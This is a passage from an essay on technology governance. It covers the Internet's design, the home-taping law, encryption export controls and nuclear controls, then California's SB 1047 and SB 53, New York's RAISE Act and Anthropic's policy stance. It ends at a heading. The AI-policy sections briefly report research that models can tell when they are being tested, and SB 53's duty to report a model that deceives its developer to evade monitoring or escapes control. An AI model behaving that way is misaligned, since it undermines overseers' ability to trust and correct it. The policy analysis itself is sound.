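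The job became political once names were worth money. In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of eight root servers, the computers that distribute the master list, to copy it from his machine instead of from the US government's contractor. They did, but a White House adviser made him reverse the change. Later that year the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit, took over the work under an agreement with the US government, which gave up its supervisory role in 2016. ICANN now approves new endings and sets the rules for trademark disputes. In 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to remove Russia's endings from the root.

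Mockapetris's Domain Name System solved a problem of scale, but it also created an office whose holder could in principle cut a country's names off the Internet. A statute would probably have specified who appointed the holder and how to appeal their decisions. Instead, the Internet's engineers and the US government had to work this out after millions of people already depended on the system. The original design also had no way to prove that the answer to a lookup was genuine. Operators began adding cryptographic signatures to the root in 2010, but most domain owners still don't sign their own names.

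### The California report's case study

In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and other academics published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. They use the Internet as their main example of path dependence. They argue that its designers built it for a small, trusted community, that researchers warned about security early, and that policymakers responded to individual incidents instead of making structural reforms. By the time the Internet became commercial, its flaws were "locked in". They recommend assessing the risks of AI and building in safety while design choices are still open, because such periods don't last indefinitely.

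Bommasani and colleagues draw their main evidence from an article from 1976 and a computer worm from 1988. The article reported 339 computer-related crimes, with an average loss of $544,000, and attributed the difficulty of security to the complexity of operating systems. The worm, written by a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris, copied itself from machine to machine and infected 5% to 10% of the Internet within a day. Morris became the first person convicted under a new federal computer-crime law, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that courts end up governing a technology when legislators do not.

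This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both examples are mostly about the computers on the network. Morris exploited programming errors and easily guessed passwords on Unix machines. IP delivered his worm like any other traffic, and would have done so even with signed routes and longer addresses. System managers could fix those weaknesses one machine at a time. BGP and IPv6, which Bommasani and colleagues don't discuss in the case study, are much better evidence that early protocol choices persist.

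Their figures for the cost are also hard to use. They write that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but put consumers' losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be $270 billion to $1.2 trillion in an economy of about $30 trillion. They don't separate the harm caused by the network's design from the harm caused by faulty software, bad passwords or ordinary fraud, which a better protocol would not have prevented.

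Some of the Internet's early omissions could still be corrected later. Clark's 1988 paper also didn't mention congestion, which was so bad at the time that he later thought the Internet had been in danger of not working at all. In October 1986, the speed of a connection between two sites in Berkeley about 400 yards apart fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Van Jacobson, who worked at one of the sites, changed TCP so that a sender slows down when packets go missing. The change spread quickly through Berkeley's free version of Unix. Updated computers could still communicate with old ones, so nobody had to wait for most others to update first. Encryption on the web spread for a similar reason, since a browser and a website can use it without changing the networks between them.

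The Internet's history therefore supports a narrower lesson than the one in the California report. Omissions were hardest to repair when a fix helped only after many others had adopted it. The report acknowledges that AI differs from the Internet, partly because developers can test a model in isolation and have more control over its release. A company can add a safety filter to its own model without waiting for others. A shared system for identifying AI agents would be much more like BGP because it would depend on wide adoption, so early decisions about it would matter more.

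### Could the designers have known?

The designers knew that some users were hostile. In December 1973, Bob Metcalfe warned in a Request for Comments that ARPANET sites were too easy to break into. Two high-school students in Los Angeles had already obtained the most powerful password on one system. Clark's 1988 paper describes networks that exchanged routes even though their operators did not completely trust each other.

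The designers of the early Internet protocols may not have known how to make them secure. Until 1976, the published methods of encryption required two computers to share a secret key in advance, which is impractical on a network meant to connect strangers. That year, three years after work on TCP began, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way around this, but the calculations were slow on the computers of the time. The Defense Department, the one customer that could have insisted on more security, instead moved its operational users onto a separate network in 1983.

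The shortage of addresses would have been easier to avoid. Vint Cerf, who chose the 32-bit length in 1977, has said he thought he was choosing it for an experiment. The designers could have chosen a longer address without foreseeing smartphones, if they had considered that the experiment might succeed. Doubling the length would have provided about 18 billion billion addresses and added eight bytes to a packet's header, which Clark says is typically 40 bytes. For a packet with 1,000 bytes of data, the header would have grown from 4% of the data's size to 4.8%. A single typed character would have needed 49 bytes instead of 41, a more noticeable increase on the slow lines of the time.

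### Would security have let a rival win?

TCP/IP might have been less popular if it had been stricter about security. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) lists adequate protection against threats among the factors behind "wild" success, separately from the basic factors that get a protocol adopted. The Internet Architecture Board defines a wildly successful protocol as one that people use widely in ways its designers did not anticipate. On this account, security matters most after a protocol has spread, when changing it is hardest.

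A demanding security requirement would have threatened several of the advantages that helped TCP/IP beat OSI. Programmers would have had to write more code before they could run anything. Slow machines might have been unable to join the network. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption, so Berkeley could not have distributed the software abroad as freely.

But TCP/IP was several years ahead of OSI. A delay of a year or two would probably not have changed the winner, though five or six years might have, especially as the US government was then planning to buy OSI products. Longer addresses would have taken far less time than that, and so would a rule that every network keep a shared list of who held which addresses and check routes against it. There were then few enough networks for one office to maintain the list by hand. The list would not have stopped a determined attacker,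 but it could have caught simple mistakes and made checking routes a condition of joining.

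## Home taping, encryption and the limits of enforcement

Popular network protocols need little enforcement, but rules meant to stop people from copying music or keeping secrets have to be enforced. In the 1990s the United States tried to stop both by regulating digital technology, and failed. The home-taping law applied to the wrong machines, so every manufacturer could obey it while copying went on as before. The encryption rules did cover the right products, but the government couldn't stop people from copying those products or writing their own.

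### The bargain over digital tape

In the mid-1980s electronics companies began selling digital recorders to consumers. Copying a cassette added hiss, and copying the copy added more, which kept home taping within limits. A digital copy was nearly perfect, and so was a copy of that copy. If one person copied a disc for three friends, each of them copied it for three more, and so on, the tenth round alone would produce 59,049 copies, all about as good as the original.

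Nobody was sure whether taping music at home was legal. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1984 that people could tape television programmes to watch later, and the electronics and music industries disagreed about whether this applied to music. They negotiated a compromise, which Congress enacted as the *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992*. Every digital audio recorder for consumers had to include the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. This system allows unlimited copies of an original but blocks copies of those copies, so it would have stopped the chain above at the first three friends. Manufacturers and importers also had to pay copyright owners 2% of a recorder's wholesale price, usually between $1 and $8, and 3% of the price of blank digital tapes and discs. In return, copyright owners gave up the right to sue companies for making the recorders or consumers for using them at home.

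A law like this is fairly easy to enforce because recorders are physical objects that pass through factories, customs and shops, and few companies make them. Copyright owners could sue a company that broke the rules, and a court could impound its machines.

### Why the Act left out computers

The Act covered a machine only if the "primary purpose" of its recording function was to copy music. This excluded personal computers, which mostly recorded data and programs. Congress also narrowed the kind of recording that counted. An early draft used the term "phonorecord", which covers almost any object that stores sounds. After consulting computer and telecommunications companies, Congress replaced it with "digital musical recording", an object that contains only sounds and material incidental to them. This definition included compact discs but excluded a hard drive with a word processor on it.

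Judge Edwards (2020), in *Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, Inc. v. DENSO International America, Inc.*, traced these changes to the computer industry, which said it would have vigorously opposed the bill if it had covered computers. Congress also wanted the definitions to be "technologically neutral", so that they would cover future recorders. But the "only sounds" test excluded any storage device with more than one use, and such devices were about to become much more common.

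The gap became obvious in 1998, when Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a cassette-sized player for MP3 files, which take up about a twelfth of the space of the original recording with little loss of quality. Users copied songs to their computers from compact discs or the Internet, then transferred about an hour of music to the player. The Rio had no copy-control system and Diamond paid no royalties, so the Recording Industry Association of America sued. Gonzalez (2000) recounts in a law-review note that a federal judge ordered Diamond to stop making and distributing the player, then declined ten days later to extend the order. The judge still thought the Act probably covered the Rio, because otherwise any company could escape the law by passing music through a computer first.

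The appeal court ruled in June 1999 that the Act did not cover the Rio. Judge O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, reasoned that the player copied from hard drives, which contain programs as well as sounds and so are not digital musical recordings. He accepted that companies might be able to avoid the law this way, but wrote that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole".

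Making the Rio comply would have achieved very little. MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes, and the copy-control system treated a file without codes as an original, which people could copy freely. The Rio couldn't pass its files on to another device, so O'Scannlain concluded that it already allowed less copying than the system would have. The player sold for under $200, so the royalty would have been less than $4.

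The same definitions decided the 2020 case, about car stereos that copied compact discs onto a built-in hard drive. Edwards and his colleagues held that the Act did not cover the stereos because their drives also contained other material. They refused to count the part of a drive reserved for music as a separate object. By then the Act was raising almost no money. The Copyright Royalty Board (2017) announced that the 2016 royalties would not cover the cost of managing and distributing them.

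In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) use the Act as an example of a government regulating in anticipation and getting it wrong. They say the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They are right about the result, but lack of foresight only partly explains it. Digital recorders had been on sale for several years, and Congress discussed computers at length before exempting them. Legislators may well have underestimated how soon people would keep music on computers, since a single compact disc would then have filled hundreds of floppy disks. Even if they had foreseen it, they would have had to overcome the computer industry's opposition to pass a broader law.

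A broader law might also have been impossible to enforce. It would have required every computer to obey the copying codes, but anyone who could program could have written software that ignored them. The government had the same problem when it tried to control encryption software.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a government technology. The invention of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely, alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes intercepting foreign communications. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, writes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) that the NSA failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. It then told a professional society for engineers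 that a symposium on the subject would violate arms-export rules. After hostile press coverage and hearings in Congress, the agency tried discussing the problem with academics, and from 1979 the two sides worked out a limited system for reviewing research.

Vermeer credits this early success to agreement about what the rules were for. But agreement was also easier when few companies had money at stake. Over the next two decades, banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption, and the consensus broke down.

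The government classed encryption products as munitions. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), companies generally needed special permission to export products with keys longer than 40 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. In January 1997, it took three and a half hours to break a 40-bit key by trying one combination after another. At that speed, a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years, and a 128-bit key more than 100,000 billion billion years. By the end of the decade, a network of nearly 100,000 personal computers had broken a 56-bit key in less than a day, but nobody had publicly broken a 128-bit key.

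The export limit also affected Americans, because few companies wanted to develop a strong version of each product for the United States and a weak one for everyone else. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the Clinton administration used export controls partly as an indirect way to influence which products Americans could buy.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the administration proposed a way to give people strong encryption without shutting out the police. A chip called Clipper would encrypt telephone calls, and two government agencies would each hold part of a spare key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts and listen in. The government adopted the chip as a standard for its own sensitive but unclassified calls in 1994 and hoped industry would follow.

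Industry refused, mainly because government agencies would hold the keys. Companies expected that nobody would buy a product if the US government could get its key. As with GOSIP, the rule requiring federal agencies to buy OSI products, the government tried to shape the market through its own purchases and failed.

Clipper was an attempt to tie encryption to a physical chip. A government can supervise a chip factory much more easily than everyone who writes software. But an ordinary computer could do the same job as the chip, so people who wanted encryption without a spare key didn't need special hardware. General-purpose computers had undermined the home-taping law in much the same way.

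The administration then proposed that private companies hold the spare keys. From the end of 1996 it let companies export 56-bit encryption products if they promised to build in a spare-key system within two years. It dropped this condition in 1998.

### PGP, printed books and the courts

The programmer Phil Zimmermann had meanwhile written Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program with 128-bit encryption and no spare key. A version spread on the Internet. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for several years and took no action.

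The export rules applied to software but not to printed books. In 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's business, arranged for a Swiss company to build its own version of PGP from specifications in a book he had written. A Dutch firm sold the result under the PGP name. Network Associates believed it had broken no law, because it had exported only a book and given the Swiss company no technical help.

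The distinction between books and disks also reached the courts. The State Department let Philip Karn export a book of encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not a disk containing the same code. A federal court accepted the government's argument that the disk would make it easier for foreign intelligence services to encrypt their messages. In another case, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued that the export rules violated his freedom of speech. An appeal court agreed with him in May 1999 by two votes to one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the dissenting judge thought most people used source code to protect their messages, not to express ideas. The court withdrew its opinion that September so that more judges could hear the case. In April 2000 another appeal court held that source code was protected speech, but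 left open whether national security could justify restricting it.

These cases put pressure on the government, but it loosened the rules before any of them settled whether the controls were constitutional. By 1997 a survey had found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 800 from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. The following month, officials told Bernstein that he could put his code on his website.

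Vermeer thinks the export controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, although motivated users could still get it. Officials defended the policy at the time on similar grounds, arguing that strong products existed but few people used them. Export controls can therefore make a technology less common, especially among people who use whatever comes with their computers. They are much less useful against foreign intelligence services and careful terrorists, the users who worried the government most.

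The costs are also uncertain. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute predicted that the policy would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. That figure included indirect effects across the whole economy, and the government abandoned most of the policy before anyone could test the prediction.

### How export-grade encryption failed in 2015

The controls were still weakening web security fifteen years after the government had loosened them. To comply with the limits, engineers had built a weak "export-grade" option into the protocol that protects web traffic. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that tricked modern browsers into using that option.

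When a browser connects to a secure website, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the website's server chooses one. The two computers then use a public key from the server to agree on a secret key for the rest of the connection. Public keys have to be much longer than the 40-bit and 56-bit keys described above, because mathematical shortcuts make public keys easier to break. Export-grade public keys had only 512 bits, while most secure websites in 2015 used 2,048-bit keys.

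The attack needed someone who could intercept the connection, such as the operator of a café's wireless network. The attacker changed the browser's message to request export-grade encryption. Many servers still supported this option and sent back a 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected a key it hadn't requested, but a bug in several popular browsers made them accept it. By 2015 an attacker could break such a key in hours with rented computers. Some servers used the same weak key for every visitor until the next restart, so the attacker could break it in advance, then read or alter visitors' traffic.

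Hardly anyone still needed export-grade encryption, but it was dangerous as long as an attacker could switch it on. The flaw was easier to fix than the Internet's routing protocol, because each website's owner could remove the option without waiting for anyone else, once they knew it was there. Vermeer gives a later example from 2023, when researchers found vulnerabilities linked to export-grade encryption in a radio standard that public safety organisations use in many countries.

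### Friedman's one willing country

The failure of the encryption controls fits an argument David Friedman made in Cato Unbound in 2018, during a debate on planning for general AI. He wrote that opponents are unlikely to block a useful technology, because countries differ in religion, politics and prejudices, and only one of them has to accept it. He added that people rarely face a single decision about whether to accept a technology, because it arrives in steps that each seem small. Societies that would reject the genetic engineering of humans already accept sperm donors and embryo selection. He thought similar steps could lead from the computer on his desk to a machine with human intelligence, though he did not claim to know whether anyone could write the program for it.

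Suppose 190 countries can develop a technology, and each has a 2% chance of allowing it. If they decide independently, there is a 98% chance that at least one will allow it. If only three countries can develop it, the chance falls to 6%. The argument therefore depends on there being many possible suppliers. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because real governments imitate and pressure each other.

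Friedman's argument is about whether a technology will exist. Rules in other countries could still control its spread unless copying is cheap enough for a product from one permissive country to soon reach everyone else, and production requires no materials or equipment that other governments can see and withhold. PGP met all these conditions. A copy cost almost nothing, hundreds of companies outside the United States could produce a substitute, and the only equipment anyone needed was an ordinary computer.

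Many technologies are easier to control than home taping or encryption. Chesterman agrees that companies tend to look for permissive countries, but points out that states keep considerable power over markets, infrastructure and essential materials. A country that bans a type of car can stop imports at the port, even if a neighbouring country builds millions of them.

### Why nuclear material is easier to control

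These conditions don't hold for nuclear weapons, which have spread less than predicted. In the 1960s President Kennedy predicted that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. Dozens of countries have since become capable of building or acquiring them, but only ten have done so, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled its weapons.

At first, the United States tried to control nuclear knowledge as well as materials. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material and the related technical information, and prohibited exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. Leaked information can't be made secret again, and a country with good scientists can rediscover it without a leak.

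Nuclear material was easier to control than bomb designs. Anyone can copy a design, but each new bomb needs its own highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Few countries can produce either, and production takes large plants that inspectors can visit and satellites can photograph. Other governments can also detect nuclear tests and track the missiles that would carry the weapons. International controls therefore concentrated on materials, tests and missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, most countries eventually joined the nonproliferation treaty of 1968, and the main exporters of nuclear materials began coordinating their controls in 1974.

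Friedman could correctly reply that North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the rules. Controls on material have limited the number of nuclear states and probably slowed the newer ones, but they have not stopped every determined government. How much this failure matters depends on how dangerous the technology is. A world with ten nuclear states is much safer than one with fifty, so slowing the spread helps a great deal. But if a single use of a technology could cause a global catastrophe, controls that stop all but one country may not be enough.

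### RAND's four comparisons

Vermeer compares nuclear technology and encryption with two other technologies, the Internet and genetic engineering. He chose them partly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI. His ratings of the features most relevant to governance are as follows:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
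| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The Internet gets a "no" for risk because nobody saw an obvious threat to human safety or national security when it began. The ratings for genetic engineering are for the time of the Asilomar conference in 1975 and leave out biological weapons.

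Encryption is the only one of the four without physical assets that a government can control, and Vermeer treats it as a cautionary tale. He concludes that rules about knowledge and software are often necessary but rarely enough on their own. He also thinks governance works better when a technology's developers agree with the government about its purpose, and when trusted public bodies work with private ones. A widely shared fear of war supported nuclear controls. The Asilomar biologists largely agreed about the risks and turned to the National Academy of Sciences for help, while the NSA and the software industry ended up as opponents over encryption.

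Four cases can't show which of these features matters most, especially when several of them occur together. We can learn little about enforcement from the Internet, because governments had few dangers to control when it began. Genetic engineering is more informative, because it still depended on physical assets after much of the agreement was gone. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. Clinical work of this kind involves patients and laboratories, which governments already regulate. He was able to do it in China even though it violated regulations there. Other researchers knew about it and did not stop him, and he went to prison only after the children had been born.

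Vermeer thinks the right model for governing AI depends on how dangerous it is and what is needed to build it. If dangerous systems need large resources and equipment that governments can monitor, most obviously advanced AI chips, he thinks elements of nuclear governance could work. If AI turns out to pose little danger, governments could leave most of the rules to private standards bodies, as they did with the Internet. The hardest case is AI that is both dangerous and easy to build on ordinary computers. For that case, he warns against repeating the encryption controls and suggests something closer to Asilomar, with public bodies helping researchers to agree on limits. This would depend on voluntary restraint, and Vermeer acknowledges that agreement may be impossible. He notes that when an open letter in 2023 asked AI developers to pause, even many of its signatories carried on.

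## California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to require the developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which mainly requires companies to disclose how they address the most serious risks. By Newsom's count, California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so a state law could cover much of the industry without federal legislation.

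### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harms", such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. It covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A model had to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds, so as computing became cheaper, smaller companies could have trained models of the same size without coming under the law.

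SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut down every copy it controlled before training a covered model. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. An outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the regulatory system. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the state attorney general could have held developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for the cheapest model covered.

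SB 1047 would have set a de facto national standard, because Congress had passed nothing comparable. The industry lobbied intensely against it (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*), and OpenAI was among the opponents (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have stifled innovation and that efforts to regulate AI properly were still at an early stage.

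Supporters thought the bill's burden was modest. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, wrote that most of the required safeguards amounted to having a policy, disclosing it to the state and following it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first asked for amendments. After the legislature made many of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

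### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected to the bill's design. He thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. He complained that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that strict standards applied to even the most basic functions of a large model. He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

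Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide to danger, but without a size threshold, the bill would have covered the small companies that its opponents said they wanted to protect. His point about how people use a system makes sense for hiring software or hospital tools, but less for a general model that could help someone design a pathogen, because the model can do that whether its developer sells it as a tutor or a laboratory assistant. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes Wiener's reply that the governor had criticised the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much.

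Newsom's demand for empirical evidence before the state made rules was harder to meet. He also wanted the rules in place before a catastrophe, so the evidence could not come from one. When he vetoed the bill, he asked three academic leaders to work out an approach. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047.

### The evidence dilemma

The academics took their description of the problem, called the evidence dilemma, from an international scientific report on AI safety by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts on limited evidence may impose useless or unnecessary precautions, while one that waits for stronger evidence may be unprepared for the harm or too late to prevent it.

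Suppose precautions cost $1 billion and would fully prevent a disaster costing $100 billion, and there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. If a government waits, it spends nothing if the danger isn't real, $1 billion if the danger is real and a warning comes in time to take the precautions, and $100 billion if the warning doesn't come in time. Waiting is then cheaper on average than acting now only if a real danger would come with timely warning more than about 81% of the time. If the chance of danger is below 1%, waiting is cheaper even if no warning ever comes. People can therefore disagree about when to act because they disagree about how likely the danger is or whether anyone will see it coming.

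In the California report of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found clear evidence that AI contributes to scams, biased decisions and privacy violations. They found growing but incomplete evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought these risks were decades away, while others expected society-wide harm within months.

Part of their answer was that lawmakers should consider simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. By this standard, the case for action had become stronger since the veto. An OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical virology. Other research suggested that models can often tell when someone is testing them, which makes reassuring results less reliable.

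Bommasani and colleagues also recommended that developers publish information about their safety practices and testing, and that outsiders check the companies' claims. Tobacco companies had suppressed independent research into their products, and oil companies had documented the risks of climate change internally while misrepresenting them in public. Bommasani and colleagues thought these cases showed why the public should not rely on a company's own account, though they did not accuse AI developers of the same motives. They wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test models and for employees who report dangers, and a system for reporting harm after release. They accepted that thresholds were necessary, but recommended that the state be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

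They did not endorse or oppose any particular bill. Their recommendations are attractive because disclosure is useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small. In the example above, disclosure raises the chance of a timely warning, which makes it safer to hold off on more expensive rules.

### Irving's case that the evidence will come too late

Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that this warning will come. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says the number is imprecise and mainly reflects several unresolved fundamental debates about AI. He expects these debates to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, and he thinks that what people do in the next two to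 ten years will determine the outcome. He therefore wants a pause in AI development now.

If the chance of danger in the earlier example were 50%, waiting would be better only if warning came early enough in about 99% of cases. This won't persuade a critic who rejects Irving's 50%, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, reject all such estimates as a basis for policy. But Irving's point about evidence doesn't depend on the exact number.

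Cotra (2026) explains in *Science and speculation* why scientific agreement might come late even if some people see the danger early. Science, like a court of law, excludes much evidence that a sensible individual would take into account. Its conclusions therefore come more slowly, but people with different starting assumptions can accept them more easily. After Arrhenius estimated global warming in 1896, scientists took roughly another eighty years to reach something like a consensus. Cotra is very worried about AI, but more than most people who share her worry, she sympathizes with the view that governments should not base policy on speculative probabilities.

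Irving's argument shows that waiting for proof can be a mistake. This is a serious objection to relying on disclosure alone, because the decisive evidence may come too late for the state to prevent the danger. The argument doesn't establish that a pause is the right response, since a pause has its own drawbacks and somebody would have to enforce it.

### What SB 53 requires

In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener used the academics' recommendations to expand SB 53, until then a narrower bill, and announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, this made California the first state with a statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law took effect in January 2026.

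The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. SB 1047 used the same compute threshold, although Newsom had criticised that bill for judging models by their size. SB 53 drops the cost threshold and applies its heaviest duties only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom could more easily accept the old compute threshold in a law with much lighter duties.

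A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its models from theft and manages risks from models it uses only internally. It must review the framework every year and publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model, covering matters such as its intended uses and supported languages.

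SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

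The two California bills compare as follows:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Release | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No general ban |
| Outside checks | An audit every year | Disclosure of how the developer uses outside evaluators |
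| Shutdown | Developer must be able to turn off copies it controls | No requirement |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53's one binding safety rule is that large developers must follow their own frameworks. A company that promises not to release a dangerous model can therefore face a penalty for releasing one. But the state sets no minimum standard for those promises, so a company with a vague framework faces less legal risk than one with a strict framework.

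### What the legislature took out

SB 53 was stronger in the summer of 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the legislature weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. An analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee lists many of the changes. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. They also exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

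Legislators limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which was the most damaging change for a law about evidence. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it leads to death or injury. Near misses are often the best warning of a disaster, but under these definitions developers need not report many of them. One important exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

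Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the protections for whistleblowers. The new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

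These limits make it hard for outsiders to judge how well companies complied in 2026. They can compare a company's framework with the reports on its new models, but the incident reports and the assessments of internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. As Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains, penalties were available as soon as the law took effect, but the Office of Emergency Services does not have to begin publishing anonymised summaries of incidents until January 2027. That is fifteen months after Newsom signed the bill, and at the pace METR has measured, the length of the tasks that AI can complete will grow about eighteenfold in that time.

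From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the statute's definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but only the legislature can change them. The legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies might later pose catastrophic risks and that it might need another law, which partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

### New York's RAISE Act

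New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The New York law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

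The office may be more valuable than the shorter deadline. The California report assumed that the state would learn from companies' disclosures. That requires staff who can understand the disclosures and ask for more, but California gave the work to an emergency-management agency.

### Amodei's case for binding tests

Anthropic supported SB 53 and RAISE, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that transparency was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) defends the company's earlier caution. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form these risks would take or how to test for them. He argues that a detailed law could easily have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Disclosure would let the public see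 risks emerge, and legislators could then write precise rules.

Amodei thinks that time has come. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws convinced him that AI now has strategic consequences for nations. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to require technical tests and audits, and to block or reverse the release of models that fail. He worries that even the policies governments are now considering are at least a year behind the technology.

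This sequence is sensible because a light law can come first and a more burdensome one can wait until legislators know what it should say. But events were less orderly than Amodei's summary suggests. SB 53 had been in force for only about five months when he declared transparency insufficient, and the evidence he considers decisive came largely from what a company had found in its own model. Legislators had little time to learn from the law before its leading corporate supporter wanted them to go further. Amodei had also told Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047, which went well beyond transparency, would probably do more good than harm, so he cannot have thought then that the danger of legislating too early was overwhelming.

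### Anthropic's leaked bill

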